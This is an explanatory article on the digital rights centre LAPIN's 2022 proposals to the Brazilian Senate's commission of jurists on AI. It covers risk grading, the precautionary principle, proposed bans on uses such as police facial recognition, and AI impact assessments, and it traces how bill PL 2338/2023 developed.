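# Cynthia Picolo and LAPIN's proposals to the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on AI (2022)

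## The commission, the bill and LAPIN's part in them

In 2022 a commission of jurists wrote a draft law on artificial intelligence (AI) for Brazil's Senate. The Senate's president filed the draft in May 2023 as bill PL 2338/2023, and the Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. The bill then moved to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, which had not voted on it as of August 2026.

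The Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet (LAPIN), an independent Brasília centre for research and advocacy on digital policy, tried to shape the draft while the commission was at work. José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, a founding member of the centre, spoke on its behalf at a public hearing on 28 April 2022. Its director, Cynthia Picolo, co-wrote and reviewed proposals and sent them to the commission on 30 June.

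### The commission and its timetable

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the commission on 17 February 2022, according to *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (Senado Federal, 2022), a speech by the commission's chair, the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva. The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes served as rapporteur, the member who drafts the report. Three AI bills were pending in Congress, and Pacheco wanted a single text to replace them. The most important was PL 21/2020, because the Chamber of Deputies had already passed it and it would have gone to the president of Brazil for signature if the Senate had agreed to it.

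The commission first met on 30 March (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022) and had 120 days to finish its work. It held twelve hearing panels over four days in April and May. Cueva set out the plan at the first panel, according to the verbatim record (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). The April panels covered what to regulate and how, the economic setting, uses in particular sectors and the grading of risk. The May panels covered rights and duties, transparency, civil liability and ways to encourage innovation. Each guest had about 15 minutes.

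Laranjeira told the commission that the 120-day deadline worried him, given how complex the subject was and how many groups it touched. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, had also expressed concern about Brazil's speed earlier that morning, saying that other governments were moving slowly. Ivar Hartmann of the business and law school Insper argued that the law was late, because AI systems had already restricted fundamental rights in documented Brazilian cases. He and Laranjeira disagreed less than it may seem, since Hartmann was complaining about years without rules and Laranjeira about a few months of drafting. None of the four commission members who questioned their panel addressed the deadline.

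The Senate later extended the commission's deadline, giving members about twice the time first planned. The commission approved its report at its tenth meeting, on 1 December, and a second volume of Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) covers that meeting. The report was published on 6 December, according to Palhares and Villela's *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* (2023). Because the hearings had ended by mid-May, the extra months helped the drafters more than the people who wanted to be heard.

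LAPIN also complained about who sat on the commission. In the opening lines of *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas*, Picolo, Buarque and colleagues (2022) mention "numerous questions" about the commission's diversity and representativeness. Rather than elaborating, they refer to an open letter from the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of about 50 Brazilian digital rights organisations to which LAPIN belongs. The letter called for a debate across sectors and disciplines. A commission of jurists was narrow by design, and the hearings made up for some of this by bringing in computer scientists such as Almeida, who could advise on the text but not vote on it.

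### PL 21/2020 and the charge of deregulation

The deputy Eduardo Bismarck had introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020, and Luísa Canziani, its rapporteur in the Chamber, rewrote it before the vote. It was mainly a statement of principles. Under the guidelines in Article 6, any public authority that came to regulate AI was to intervene only in proportion to "concrete risks", and to weigh those risks against a system's social and economic benefits and against the risks of comparable systems without AI. The same article made fault the normal basis of liability, so an injured person would have to show negligence or intent. The principle on bias was worded as a "recommendation", and one member of the public later asked the commission to delete that word because it weakened the rule.

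Laranjeira told the hearing that the bill was worse than insufficient and amounted to deregulation. He argued that AI was already subject to general law, and that a new statute with narrower rights could reduce the protection people had. His clearest example was transparency. Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD) protects people when an automated decision affects their interests, whereas PL 21/2020 required transparency only when a system affected fundamental rights. An automated credit score that raises someone's interest rate plainly affects their interests, but under PL 21/2020 that person would first have had to show that it affected a fundamental right, which is open to dispute.

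He also objected that the principles were too opaque to bring much benefit, and that the bill named no regulator and didn't even set out a procedure for existing regulators to consult one another. He compared this with Brazil's disputes over blocking apps, in which people were still waiting for a clear interpretation of the law. He said such uncertainty would hurt companies too, so the bill could harm the innovation it was meant to protect. He also feared that AI would automate existing structural racism against the people it was used on.

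His case on liability was weaker than his case on transparency. The fault rule applied "unless the law provides otherwise", which left room for stricter regimes elsewhere, including in consumer law. In June CDR gave the commission a better argument against the same clause. If pricing algorithms at rival firms settle on a common price, the directors can say that they neither ordered this nor knew about it. Under a fault rule, they would then escape liability, although consumers pay as much as under an ordinary cartel.

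Other guests read the bill differently. Fabro Steibel of the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, thought it was already built around risk and neglected innovation. Loren Spíndola, of the software industry association ABES, warned that drastic rules for something lawmakers did not yet understand would drive companies and research out of Brazil. Mendes, the rapporteur, had doubts close to Laranjeira's and asked the panel what in the pending bills did anything concrete to reduce risk.

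### What LAPIN and its coalition put forward

Laranjeira spoke for both LAPIN and CDR on the second panel, which was about models of regulation. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 2ª Reunião Ordinária Remota da CJSUBIA* (2022) lists him as an adviser to LAPIN as well as a founding member. He proposed a law modelled on the LGPD, with rights that people could invoke against any AI system and extra duties for the riskier ones. A central regulator would coordinate the sectoral agencies, and the law would ban a few uses outright. For enforcement, he recommended responsive regulation, a theory in which the regulator starts with dialogue and mild measures and moves up a "pyramid" of sanctions if a company does not cooperate.

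He was also writing his master's dissertation on that theory at the University of Brasília, and its preliminary conclusions supplied the recommendations in the submission's chapter on transparency. This is the only chapter with a traceable author. Otherwise the document jointly credits Picolo, Gabriela Buarque, Laranjeira, Tayrone Chiavone and Victor Mulin, and it lists only Picolo as reviewer.

Picolo and colleagues begin with three actors: the developer, who builds an AI system or trains its model; the deployer, who puts it to use; and the person or group its decisions affect, directly or indirectly. They grant that one company may be both developer and deployer, and that future business models may not fit these categories. The chapters that follow cover the precautionary principle (the rule that serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone can measure the risk), transparency,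 levels of risk, AI impact assessments and civil liability. The last part proposes statutory wording that the commission could have copied into its draft. LAPIN's September 2021 technical note on PL 21/2020 had covered the bill's principles, and Picolo and colleagues deliberately took up narrower questions in the new document.

Picolo sent LAPIN's proposals at 18:55 on 30 June. At 9:32 that morning she had emailed the commission a separate text for the coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Both texts discuss the grading of risk and unacceptable uses under nearly the same headings, and both cite a 2021 report from Open Loop, a Facebook programme that tries out possible regulations with companies.

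The coalition also addressed matters that LAPIN did not. It doubted that the law needed a definition of AI, and objected to the one in PL 21/2020, which was based on a system's ability to "perceive" and "interpret" its surroundings. It also wanted objective criteria for competition offences committed with AI, and limits on such conduct built into the systems' design.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) wanted to keep parts of PL 21/2020. It asked the commission to retain the clauses on free competition and on consistency with the LGPD and consumer law, and to retain and widen a clause that let developers train AI on copyrighted material. Its example was Helder Nakaya, an immunologist who used photographs of a parasite to train an algorithm that can recognise it through an ordinary microscope. Having to find and pay the owner of every photograph could have stopped such a project. CDR argued that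 copyright protects the expression in a work and that mining extracts only information, so authors lose nothing and face no new competitor. That argument still holds for research like Nakaya's, but its conclusion became harder to accept in other cases after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five months after CDR made it, because a model trained on text or pictures can produce text or pictures that compete with the originals.

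### How the commission handled the written submissions

The commission asked the Senate's legislative consultancy, its in-house research service, to consolidate the written submissions and sort them by type of author. The result was Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a draft by the consultant Frederico Quadros D'Almeida. It dates from about the end of September, two months before the commission approved its report. He counted 102 documents, though his closing list has 103 numbered entries, including some duplicates. The entries divide as follows under his labels.

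| Type of author | Entries |
|---|---|
| Private sector | 34 |
| Individuals, including several law firms | 30 |
| Civil society | 18 |
| Academia | 12 |
| Government | 6 |
| Mixed | 3 |

Business sent almost twice as many documents as civil society, and four of the 18 civil society entries came from CDR. The count is a rough measure of weight because some organizations were represented in several submissions. Amazon or its cloud division belonged to six of the associations that wrote in, and LAPIN supported both its own text and the coalition's.

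Most business submissions on PL 21/2020, including those from ABES and the banking federation Febraban, praised its principles-based approach. Submissions from civil society and academia tended to find it too weak. A research group at Mackenzie Presbyterian University pointed out that the bill did not settle which bodies would have the power to enforce it, an objection Laranjeira had also raised in April. The criticism was common by then, and the commission could have taken it from many sources.

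The note names LAPIN only in its closing list, at number 97. D'Almeida's summary covers only the definition of AI and the choice between principles and firmer rules, and it quotes CDR on both. More than 250 pages of tables follow, with extracts from the submissions grouped under 16 main themes. The tables identify each extract by type of author, not by name, so a commission member could see that some civil society group had made a point but not which one. Neither the precautionary principle nor impact assessment has its own theme, although LAPIN gave each a full chapter. Extracts on either subject would have had to go under a broader theme, such as risk-based regulation.

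The note is good evidence that the commission took steps to have the submissions summarized, but it is no evidence that any member read LAPIN's text or adopted a proposal because LAPIN had made it. Evidence of that would have to come from comparing LAPIN's proposals with the draft, and even then a resemblance may have another source.

### From draft to bill

Pacheco filed the commission's draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate then created a new committee on AI, known as CTIA, to examine the bills related to the commission's report. Senator Eduardo Gomes dates its creation to 15 August 2023 in his report on the bills. Picolo, by then LAPIN's director-president, took part by video link as one of ten guests at the committee's hearing on 26 October 2023, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023).

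Marcela Mattiuzzo spoke on the same day for Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law whose members include Amazon and Meta. She accepted risk-based regulation but objected that the bill gave people the same rights against every system, whatever its risk, with no guidance on how to adjust them. Laranjeira had asked for rights against every system in April 2022. Eighteen months later they were in the bill, and those who disagreed had to argue for changing it.

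The Senate approved its amended version of the bill on 10 December 2024, and the Chamber referred it to a special committee with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote on 9 June 2026. Motta said that the text was still being prepared and that he wanted to talk to the Senate first. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* also described Ribeiro's report as unfinished. Agreement between the houses matters because any change the Chamber makes sends the bill back to the Senate.

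In July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that he was continuing to work on such projects during the election campaign.

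## Grading risk and banning some uses

PL 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by the danger they pose. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on some and light duties on the rest. LAPIN had asked the commission for this kind of structure in June 2022, and it began its argument with what a regulator can know in advance.

### Risk, uncertainty and precaution

Picolo and colleagues define risk as the calculable probability of an event, and uncertainty as something nobody can measure. Cost-benefit analysis needs risk in this sense because it estimates future harm from how often such harm has happened before, then weighs that estimate against the benefits. LAPIN argued that this approach is inadequate for AI because the methods for estimating probabilities are still too weak and the technology keeps changing. Publishing a system's source code may also not be enough to explain its decisions. Compensation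 achieves little when harm is irreparable.

LAPIN therefore wanted precaution among the law's guiding principles. It separated precaution from prevention, which deals with dangers that data have already confirmed.

The principle has a weak, a moderate and a strong version, which differ mainly in who must act while the facts are unclear. For example, software that ranks patients for intensive care might put some of them at a disadvantage, but nobody knows whether it does. Under the weak version, a regulator may step in if there are plausible grounds to expect harm, and should look for data to support that belief. The moderate version requires the authorities to reduce the uncertainty, so they investigate cause and effect, set safety margins and decide which risks are acceptable. Under the strong version, the seller has the burden of proof and must clear up the doubts before any hospital uses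 the software, and a regulator could ban it without solid evidence of harm.

Picolo and colleagues read the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act as applying a moderate version of the precautionary principle, although the proposal never names it. They pointed to its criteria for unacceptable risk, its rules on risk management and transparency, and its checks that systems comply with the law. They wrote that Brazil could adopt either the moderate or the strong version, but didn't say which they preferred. The difference is large, since the strong version would require developers to prove their products safe before launch.

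The usual argument for precaution concerns catastrophes, and few AI errors are catastrophes, so they also had to stretch the concept. In a footnote, they suggest that "catastrophic" can mean "irreparable" in the Brazilian debate. That reading suits a wrongful imprisonment or a death, but it suits a refused loan much less well, because a bank can reverse the refusal.

Ivar Hartmann had already opposed the idea at the April hearing (Senado Federal, *Reunião 28/04/2022*, 2022). He had argued since 2009 that precaution does not apply to new technologies unless they affect large ecosystems or have medium- and long-term effects on nature. He said that applying it to technologies that affect groups of people would restrict rights in unpredictable and disproportionate ways, above all the rights of the companies that develop them. He still wanted the law to set concrete duties in advance and to require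 prior licensing in some sectors, giving driverless cars as an example. But he justified these measures by harms that researchers had already documented, which in LAPIN's terms is prevention.

So the two sides disagree about harms that nobody has documented yet. Later in the same talk, Hartmann made a point that supports LAPIN's position. He said that environmental law treats unpredictability as a leftover that people would like to remove, whereas AI systems are unpredictable by design. If he is right, past harm is a poor guide to what a new system will do. His complaint about proportion still stands, though, because LAPIN did not choose a version of the principle and so never settled how little evidence would be enough to restrict a product.

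The commission discussed the precautionary principle the next afternoon, at its sixth panel (Senado Federal's *Reunião 29/04/2022* (2022)). Ana Frazão, the commission member chairing the panel, noted that people disagreed even about what the principle meant. Four of the five guests supported it but had different things in mind. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, of the training and research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, wanted developers to assess a system while building it, to prevent harm and not just reduce it after release. João Paulo Candia Veiga, a political scientist at the University of São Paulo, wanted companies and regulators to identify the dangerous points together, through company reports and tests before sale. Priscila Lauande Rodrigues, a labour lawyer, named precaution as a guide for AI at work but didn't develop the point.

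André Lucas Fernandes, of the Recife law and technology institute IP.rec, came closest to answering Hartmann. He said that Brazil already applied precaution to product development as well as to the environment, and that precaution improved innovation. None of the four proposed reversing the burden of proof, so their agreement supports at most the weak or moderate version of precaution.

### A list, a set of questions, or both

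A regulator applying precaution still needs a way to identify which systems to worry about, so Picolo and colleagues took two methods from the report by Facebook's Open Loop programme.

One method is for the law to set a fixed list of sectors and uses in advance. A system is high risk only if both its sector and its use are on the list, such as software that looks for patterns of disease in health care. It makes sense to consider both because, as Gustavo Xavier de Camargo pointed out on 29 April when speaking for the industry association P&D Brasil, a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm poses a very different risk from one on a city street.

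The other method is a set of questions about the particular system. LAPIN calls a system high risk if there is a significant chance that its decisions will harm the rights and freedoms of the people affected. Possible harms include bodily injury, lost income, a damaged reputation, discrimination in prices or jobs, and psychological effects such as self-censorship, as well as collective harms such as political instability.

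Suppose a company starts selling landlords a program that reads tenants' messages and predicts who will pay the rent late. If the legal list covers only health, transport and energy, the stricter duties would not apply to the program, because lawmakers had not thought of it, even though a wrong prediction could make someone lose their home. If the law used only questions, the program would come under review, but the company could not be sure of the result. Two careful lawyers could disagree about how large a chance of wrongful eviction is "significant", and the company might learn the regulator's answer only after launch.

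LAPIN proposed combining the methods. The law would list systems that pose a high risk, especially a grave or irreparable one, and set out steps for judging other systems case by case. Those steps would apply to the landlord's program until someone added it to the list.

The combination is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with the chapter on precaution. If nobody can calculate the chance of harm from AI, a test that depends on a "significant chance" will often be inconclusive. The list fits precaution better, because lawmakers can include a use whose possible harm is grave without first estimating how likely that harm is.

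Ana Paula Bialer, a lawyer on the same April panel as Laranjeira and Hartmann, objected to fixed categories for a different reason. She argued that a risk alone should not trigger heavier rules, because a firm may already have an internal governance committee or checks that reduce bias. A fixed category puts the same burden on careful and careless firms. LAPIN's proposal could take such safeguards into account in its case-by-case steps, but not in its list. However, a regulator would use duties such as testing and documentation to find out whether the safeguards work. If a firm were exempt from those duties because it had its own committee, it would be judging its own safeguards.

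Under LAPIN's plan, medium- and low-risk systems would also have to meet minimum standards of transparency and safety and give affected people a way to respond, since even a low-risk system can make a decision that someone needs to contest. Laranjeira had asked for the same thing in April.

### The proposed bans

LAPIN thought that no duty would be enough for some uses of AI. Picolo and colleagues called a risk unacceptable when it is hard to avoid, reduce or compensate for, and they proposed that Brazil ban five technologies.

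They gave two reasons for banning facial recognition. First, it is less accurate for some racial groups, and police data already reflect structural racism, so its results can send more surveillance back to the same communities. Second, constant surveillance without cause discourages people from exercising their rights. The first reason weakens as the software improves, but the second does not. At the sixth panel, Heloisa Estellita, a criminal law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, relied only on the first. She compared the technology to a medicine that kills people with a certain gene in a country where half the population has it. She said Brazil should not use facial recognition until it works for the country's Black and mixed-race majority, but could allow it after that.

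The scope of this ban is unclear. LAPIN argues for it in relation to mass surveillance by public security forces, but its summary refers to facial recognition "in public spaces", which is much broader. Candia Veiga mentioned private companies that run São Paulo's public parks and use facial recognition to prevent theft. The summary's wording would cover these companies, though the argument about policing might not.

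Predictive policing, in which software uses data to identify suspicious situations, was on the list because LAPIN considered the data opaque, racist and inconsistent, and saw no proof of any benefit to public safety. It wanted to stop the development of autonomous weapons and investment in them because a machine would decide to kill with minimal human involvement and nobody could be held fully responsible. LAPIN classed emotion recognition among systems that exploit people's weaknesses to manipulate them, and added that facial expressions alone give no scientific basis for identifying an emotion. Social scoring rates people's trustworthiness from their conduct or personality, and can unfairly prevent them from exercising their rights.

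LAPIN also wanted the regulator to be able to add bans. This would keep the law current, but it would also let an agency outlaw a product without a vote in Congress. LAPIN suggested no procedure for adding bans.

In April Laranjeira had named the other four technologies but not weapons. Estellita and Fernandes raised weapons the next day, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Estellita doubted that anyone could program a machine to tell combatants from civilians or to judge whether lethal force was a last resort. She also feared that a government could turn such cheap weapons on its own population. Fernandes proposed a test that would cover both weapons and police facial recognition, in which a sign of inadmissible risk is that nobody can restore the victim to the earlier situation. This test is clearer than LAPIN's, but a strict reading would cover any system that can cause a death,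 including a driverless car.

### The evidence on police facial recognition

The best-known evidence in LAPIN's text was a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classify faces by gender, and found them more accurate for white men than for Black women. The study is strong evidence of bias, but police use a different function, which compares a face with those of wanted people, so the error rates do not carry over directly.

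Picolo and colleagues relied on press reports of mistaken detentions in Brazil, including that of a woman in Rio de Janeiro in 2019. They also cited COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend, and wrote that it affected parole without any human intervention. Candia Veiga described such tools as giving a suggestion to a judge, who then decides, but he still wanted to ban them.

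Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a 2025 briefing for the deputies examining the bill, describes three newer cases of facial recognition errors. In 2023 police took a woman away in a van after one such error, and in 2024 a man was wrongly detained at a stadium. In April 2025 São Paulo's system mistook an elderly man for a fugitive rapist. The briefing also cites a 2025 national survey of police facial recognition by the research centre CESeC. The coalition concludes that the technology does more harm than good, especially to Black people. The three cases show that serious errors continued after 2022, but they aren't enough to establish that the harm outweighs the good without knowing how many people the cameras scanned, how many arrests were correct and how the errors fell across racial groups.

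The defence of facial recognition at the hearings was weak. Candia Veiga opposed a ban and preferred specific rules, saying that cameras used by military police had reduced theft and other crime. Fernandes replied that those were cameras on officers' vests, which monitor the police and do not identify people in a crowd. A better argument is that facial recognition can help find missing people and fugitives, and senators later wrote both purposes into the bill.

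### From the commission's draft to the Senate's text

Laura Schertel Mendes presented the commission's draft on 1 December 2022 (Senado Federal's *Reunião 01/12/2022* (2022)). Its principles included "prevention, precaution and mitigation of systemic risks". LAPIN had wanted the word "precaution" included, but the commission listed it alongside prevention and did not choose between the weak, moderate and strong versions. By LAPIN's reasoning about the EU proposal, a law that names unacceptable uses in advance is moderate, regardless of its stated principles. Both the draft and the text the Senate passed in 2024 name such uses.

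Mendes said the list of high-risk systems was deliberately exhaustive, so that companies could be certain whether it covered their systems. It included recruitment, credit assessment, medical diagnosis, critical infrastructure, driverless vehicles and border control. Every supplier would have to classify a system before putting it on the market, mostly by checking it against the list. This approach is closer to the fixed list than to LAPIN's combination. The commission did accept minimum duties for all systems, mainly on transparency.

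The Senate changed both parts. Under Article 12 of the text it sent to the Chamber, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede quotes, a company "may" carry out the preliminary assessment, and doing so counts as good practice. Article 14 contains the high-risk list. Article 15 sets criteria for adding to it, and Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact study before anything is added. Sectoral agencies deal with technical questions in their own markets, while a central authority keeps the system consistent.

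Under the Senate's text, an agency can therefore extend the stricter rules to new uses, but slowly. If the landlord's program were not on the list, its maker could skip the assessment, and the program would stay outside the stricter rules until an agency noticed it and completed the procedure. The coalition wants to make the assessment compulsory, with simpler rules or exemptions for small firms. It says this would not affect innovation at all, because the bill exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. That claim is too strong, since a company ready to launch would still have to do the assessment, but checking its own product against a list takes little work.

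The coalition also wants the high-risk list to remain open to additions. It asked deputies to restore credit scoring, which the commission had included, and large-scale recommendation of online content that aims to maximise the time people spend on a service and endangers rights such as freedom of expression.

The Chamber's rapporteur had not finished his report as of June 2026, so the dispute was still over the Senate's articles. The bans compare as follows.

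| Use | LAPIN, 2022 | Commission's draft, 2022 | Senate's text, 2024 | CDR's request, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public spaces | Ban | Real-time police use only under a federal law | Ban on real-time identification, with four exceptions (Art. 13, IV) | Ban for public security, no exceptions |
| Predicting crime | Ban | Not among the bans | Ban on rating a person's risk of offending (Art. 13, I), but some profiling is high risk (Art. 14, X) | Ban on the profiling too |
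| Autonomous weapons | Ban | Not among the bans | Ban (Art. 13, III) | Keep the ban |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Not among the bans | High risk (Art. 14, XI) | Ban in public and semi-open places, except for supervised clinical use |
| Social scoring | Ban | Ban for public authorities | Ban for public authorities if illegitimate or disproportionate (Art. 13, II) | Keep the Senate's wording |

The commission's other two bans covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, where these lead people to endanger their health or safety. Mendes said consumer law already prohibited much of this. The commission banned only one of LAPIN's five technologies, social scoring, and only when the state used it. Laranjeira had wanted the ban to cover companies too. The Senate moved closer to LAPIN's position on weapons and on predicting crime.

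On facial recognition the Senate's wording looks stricter than the commission's, but in practice it may be looser. Under the commission's draft, police could not use real-time identification until Congress passed a separate law with detailed conditions. Article 13 itself gives the permission, in four situations:

- a criminal investigation, with a judge's prior approval, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other way to obtain proof;
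- a search for victims or missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- a person caught committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court orders.

The last exception is the widest, because a camera system looking for one person with an outstanding warrant has to scan everyone who walks past. The exception would also seem to allow the kind of fugitive search in which São Paulo's system picked out the wrong man. As a safeguard, the Senate required a public official to review the software's match. That could prevent a wrongful arrest if the official checks carefully, but it doesn't stop the system from scanning the faces of passers-by.

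Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that the exceptions legalise most of what police already do, and that the text does not specify which risk level or duties apply to the permitted uses. It asks deputies to delete all four exceptions. But its replacement wording limits the ban to public security, which the Senate's text does not do. A shopping centre that used live facial recognition for its own commercial purposes would fall under the Senate's ban but outside the coalition's.

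The coalition's argument about intent is stronger. Several bans in Article 13 apply only to systems made "with the purpose of" causing the prohibited result, so a tool that can generate images of child sexual abuse could remain legal if its maker had not designed it for that. An outsider would also find the maker's intention hard to prove. The coalition would define these bans by what a system does. It would also remove an overlap on crime prediction. Article 13 prohibits assessing people's traits or past behaviour to estimate whether they will offend, but Article 14 treats predicting offences from personal profiles as only high risk, so a police force could argue that its software belongs under Article 14.

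## Impact assessments

Before a company put a high-risk AI system that was not banned on the market, LAPIN wanted it to produce a written study of how the system might affect people's fundamental rights. Picolo and colleagues called this an AI impact assessment. Brazilian law already provided for three similar studies, on the environment, new regulations and personal data.

The closest of these is the LGPD's data protection impact report, which describes how an organisation processes personal data, the risks this creates for people's rights and how the organisation reduces them. Picolo and colleagues considered it too narrow because it covers only the risks that data processing poses to the people whose data is used. Their proposed AI assessment would also cover the algorithm, its programming and its unpredictability. For example, a warehouse robot that injures a worker may use no personal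 data, so only the AI assessment would cover it.

The statutory wording that LAPIN proposed fits this aim badly. Article 2 makes the assessment mandatory when a system carries at least one specific risk, from bodily injury to political instability, and also meets at least one of three general conditions:

- it profiles people automatically, with legal or similarly significant effects;
- it processes sensitive data or criminal records on a large scale;
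- it systematically monitors places open to the public.

The conditions in the proposed Article 2 closely follow Article 35 of the EU's data protection regulation, and the warehouse robot meets none of them. The proposed Article 1 would require an assessment of any use likely to cause high risk. That might cover the robot, but then the conditions in Article 2 would have little purpose.

### When to assess, and who takes part

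Picolo and colleagues recommend an assessment at five moments:

- **Early design.** The developer assesses the plan, because later changes may be very expensive or impossible.
- **End of development.** The developer checks that the system works as designed and does not harm rights.
- **After a substantial change.** This means a change in how the system operates, in its training data or in its purpose. It also applies to systems whose decisions shift as they learn from new data.
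- **Before purchase or use.** The deployer assesses a system that it will run on its own data.
- **At regular intervals.** The developer or the deployer repeats the assessment every year or every two years.

The third moment is hard to apply to a system that learns continuously, because the system changes a little every day and there is no particular day when a new assessment becomes necessary. Regular reviews suit such systems better.

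LAPIN proposed that the company should take advice from lawyers and from independent specialists in fields such as computing, sociology and ethics. The company should also involve outsiders if the system could significantly affect society or a minority group. LAPIN's examples of such systems were private facial recognition in a metro, automation that could change the job market, and content moderation on social networks. Affected people, researchers and civil society could comment through hearings, online seminars or written opinions. Afterwards the company should consider publishing a summary that explains the risks without revealing trade secrets.

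LAPIN's proposed articles are stricter than this advice to companies. They require a new assessment at least once a year, which must include comments from interested or affected outsiders. Companies would have to put their assessments in a public online repository run by the regulator, though they could keep trade secrets confidential. Public bodies would have to publish theirs in full, except for personal data. Under this wording, a firm that sold software to a ministry could not keep its trade secrets out of the published assessment, as it could with a private customer.

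### The method and an example

The recommended method has eight steps, which organisations may adapt:

1. Describe the system: its context, purpose, logic, data and training, the people it affects, its benefits and the laws that apply to it.
2. Check that the purpose, and the way the system achieves it, are legal. An ethical review is strongly recommended too.
3. Decide whether outsiders should take part. Record their opinions, or the reasons for leaving them out.
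4. Identify which values the system threatens, such as equality, privacy, health or employment. Then estimate how likely and how serious each harm is.
5. Trace each risk to its source, and adopt measures to remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level.
6. Check that the system really serves its purpose and that no reasonable, less intrusive method would achieve the same result.
7. Justify any remaining risk and plan how to limit or repair the harm. If the remaining risk is high, consult the regulator before using the system.
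8. Document the answers and decide whether to publish a summary.

Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model and retrains it on its own customers' data. The vendor has already assessed the model twice, during design and at the end of development. Under LAPIN's proposals, the lender must also assess it before use. Retraining the model makes the lender a developer too, because LAPIN's definition of development includes selecting data and training a model.

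The lender describes a model that predicts missed payments from income, payment history and postcode. It checks the LGPD and consumer law, and asks a consumer association for comments. At step 4 it notices that most of its past customers had salaried jobs. The training data therefore include few street vendors or other people with irregular incomes, and the model gives them low scores. This threatens equality, and the harm is serious for a vendor who needs a loan to stay in business.

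The risk comes from sparse data, so the lender adds records of rent and bill payments and has an employee review refusals in this group. It then finds that the model predicts almost as well without postcodes and stops using them. Some of the gap between salaried and other applicants remains. The lender can explain why it accepts this gap and how it will correct wrong refusals, or it can call the remaining risk high and consult the regulator.

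The lender knows little about the data the vendor first trained the model on. LAPIN's articles do not require the vendor to share its assessments with the lender, although the lender could look in the public repository for versions with the trade secrets removed.

The lender also decides whether the remaining risk is high. Picolo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "acceptable risk" has no clear definition and that each company will reach its own conclusion. They note that IBM stopped developing facial recognition because of its risks while other companies continued. If a company cannot reduce a system's high remaining risk, their proposed Article 4 would require it to suspend the system until it presents results that the regulator confirms. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as in the strong version of precaution, but only after the company has reported a high risk in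 its own product, so a lender that calls the gap acceptable can keep using the model.

### The Open Loop trial

LAPIN relied on a trial by Facebook's Open Loop programme as evidence that assessments help. *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes how, in autumn 2020, Facebook and the consulting firm Considerati worked with ten AI companies active in Europe. In the first week, the companies read an invented law that required impact assessments. They applied it to one of their products in the second week and commented on it in the third. In the fourth, they received a guide with a step-by-step method, lists of values and harms, and examples of safeguards. Two companies took part only in the first week.

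All the participants identified risks, but mostly technical ones such as biased data. Before they had the guide, they noticed wider effects on society much less often. After reading it, RiAtlas, an Italian firm whose software classifies patients' health, realised that insurers might use its results to set individual policies. All the participants said they would revise their assessments after reading the guide. Most had not judged how serious their risks were, and they were unsure how to tell whether their safeguards worked. Feedzai, which estimates the risk of fraud when people apply for bank accounts, warned that the lack of guidance on this point left companies too much discretion.

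Picolo and colleagues wrote that every participant in the trial became better at identifying and reducing risks, but the results were more mixed. Andrade and Kontschieder call the law on its own "only partly successful", and only half the participants felt confident that they could comply with it. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody measured whether any product became less harmful.

The sample was also very small. Andrade and Kontschieder report the share of participants who completed each step of the method before seeing the guide. Every figure is a multiple of 20%, which would not be possible with answers from all eight companies, so probably only five answered.

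LAPIN also linked the trial to a quoted promise of greater efficiency and faster delivery to market, though the trial did not measure speed to market. LAPIN's later report on the subject, *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais* (Lemos, Buarque and colleagues, 2023), attributes the quotation to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank.

Facebook had an interest in the trial's result. The European Commission was considering checks by regulators or outside auditors before high-risk systems went into use, and Facebook had proposed self-assessment as a more flexible alternative. The trial is therefore most convincing where it shows the limits of self-assessment. For example, companies that had only the legal text overlooked harm to society. The trial supports giving companies detailed guidance along with any legal duty, but it is weak evidence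 that the duty would protect anyone.

### Cost and trade secrets

Facebook argued that outside checks before release could overburden developers and hold back innovation. This objection is weaker against an assessment that companies carry out themselves. In the trial, participants most often estimated that the assessment would take between 5 and 50 hours of work. All of them would involve both lawyers and engineers, and some would need outside counsel, which is expensive for a startup.

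Under LAPIN's timetable, the lender would have to repeat this work. Assessing its model before launch, after a later retraining and at the yearly review could take up to 150 hours, or almost four weeks' work for one person, although the later rounds could reuse much of the first. Andrade and Kontschieder recommend combining the assessment with the one that data protection law already requires, so that companies do not do the same work twice.

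LAPIN replied that early assessment saves money, because a design is cheaper to change than a finished product. Lemos and colleagues add that it can prevent lawsuits. They also accept that small firms may have no specialists or money for consultants, so they would let these firms do a simpler assessment that keeps the core of the full one.

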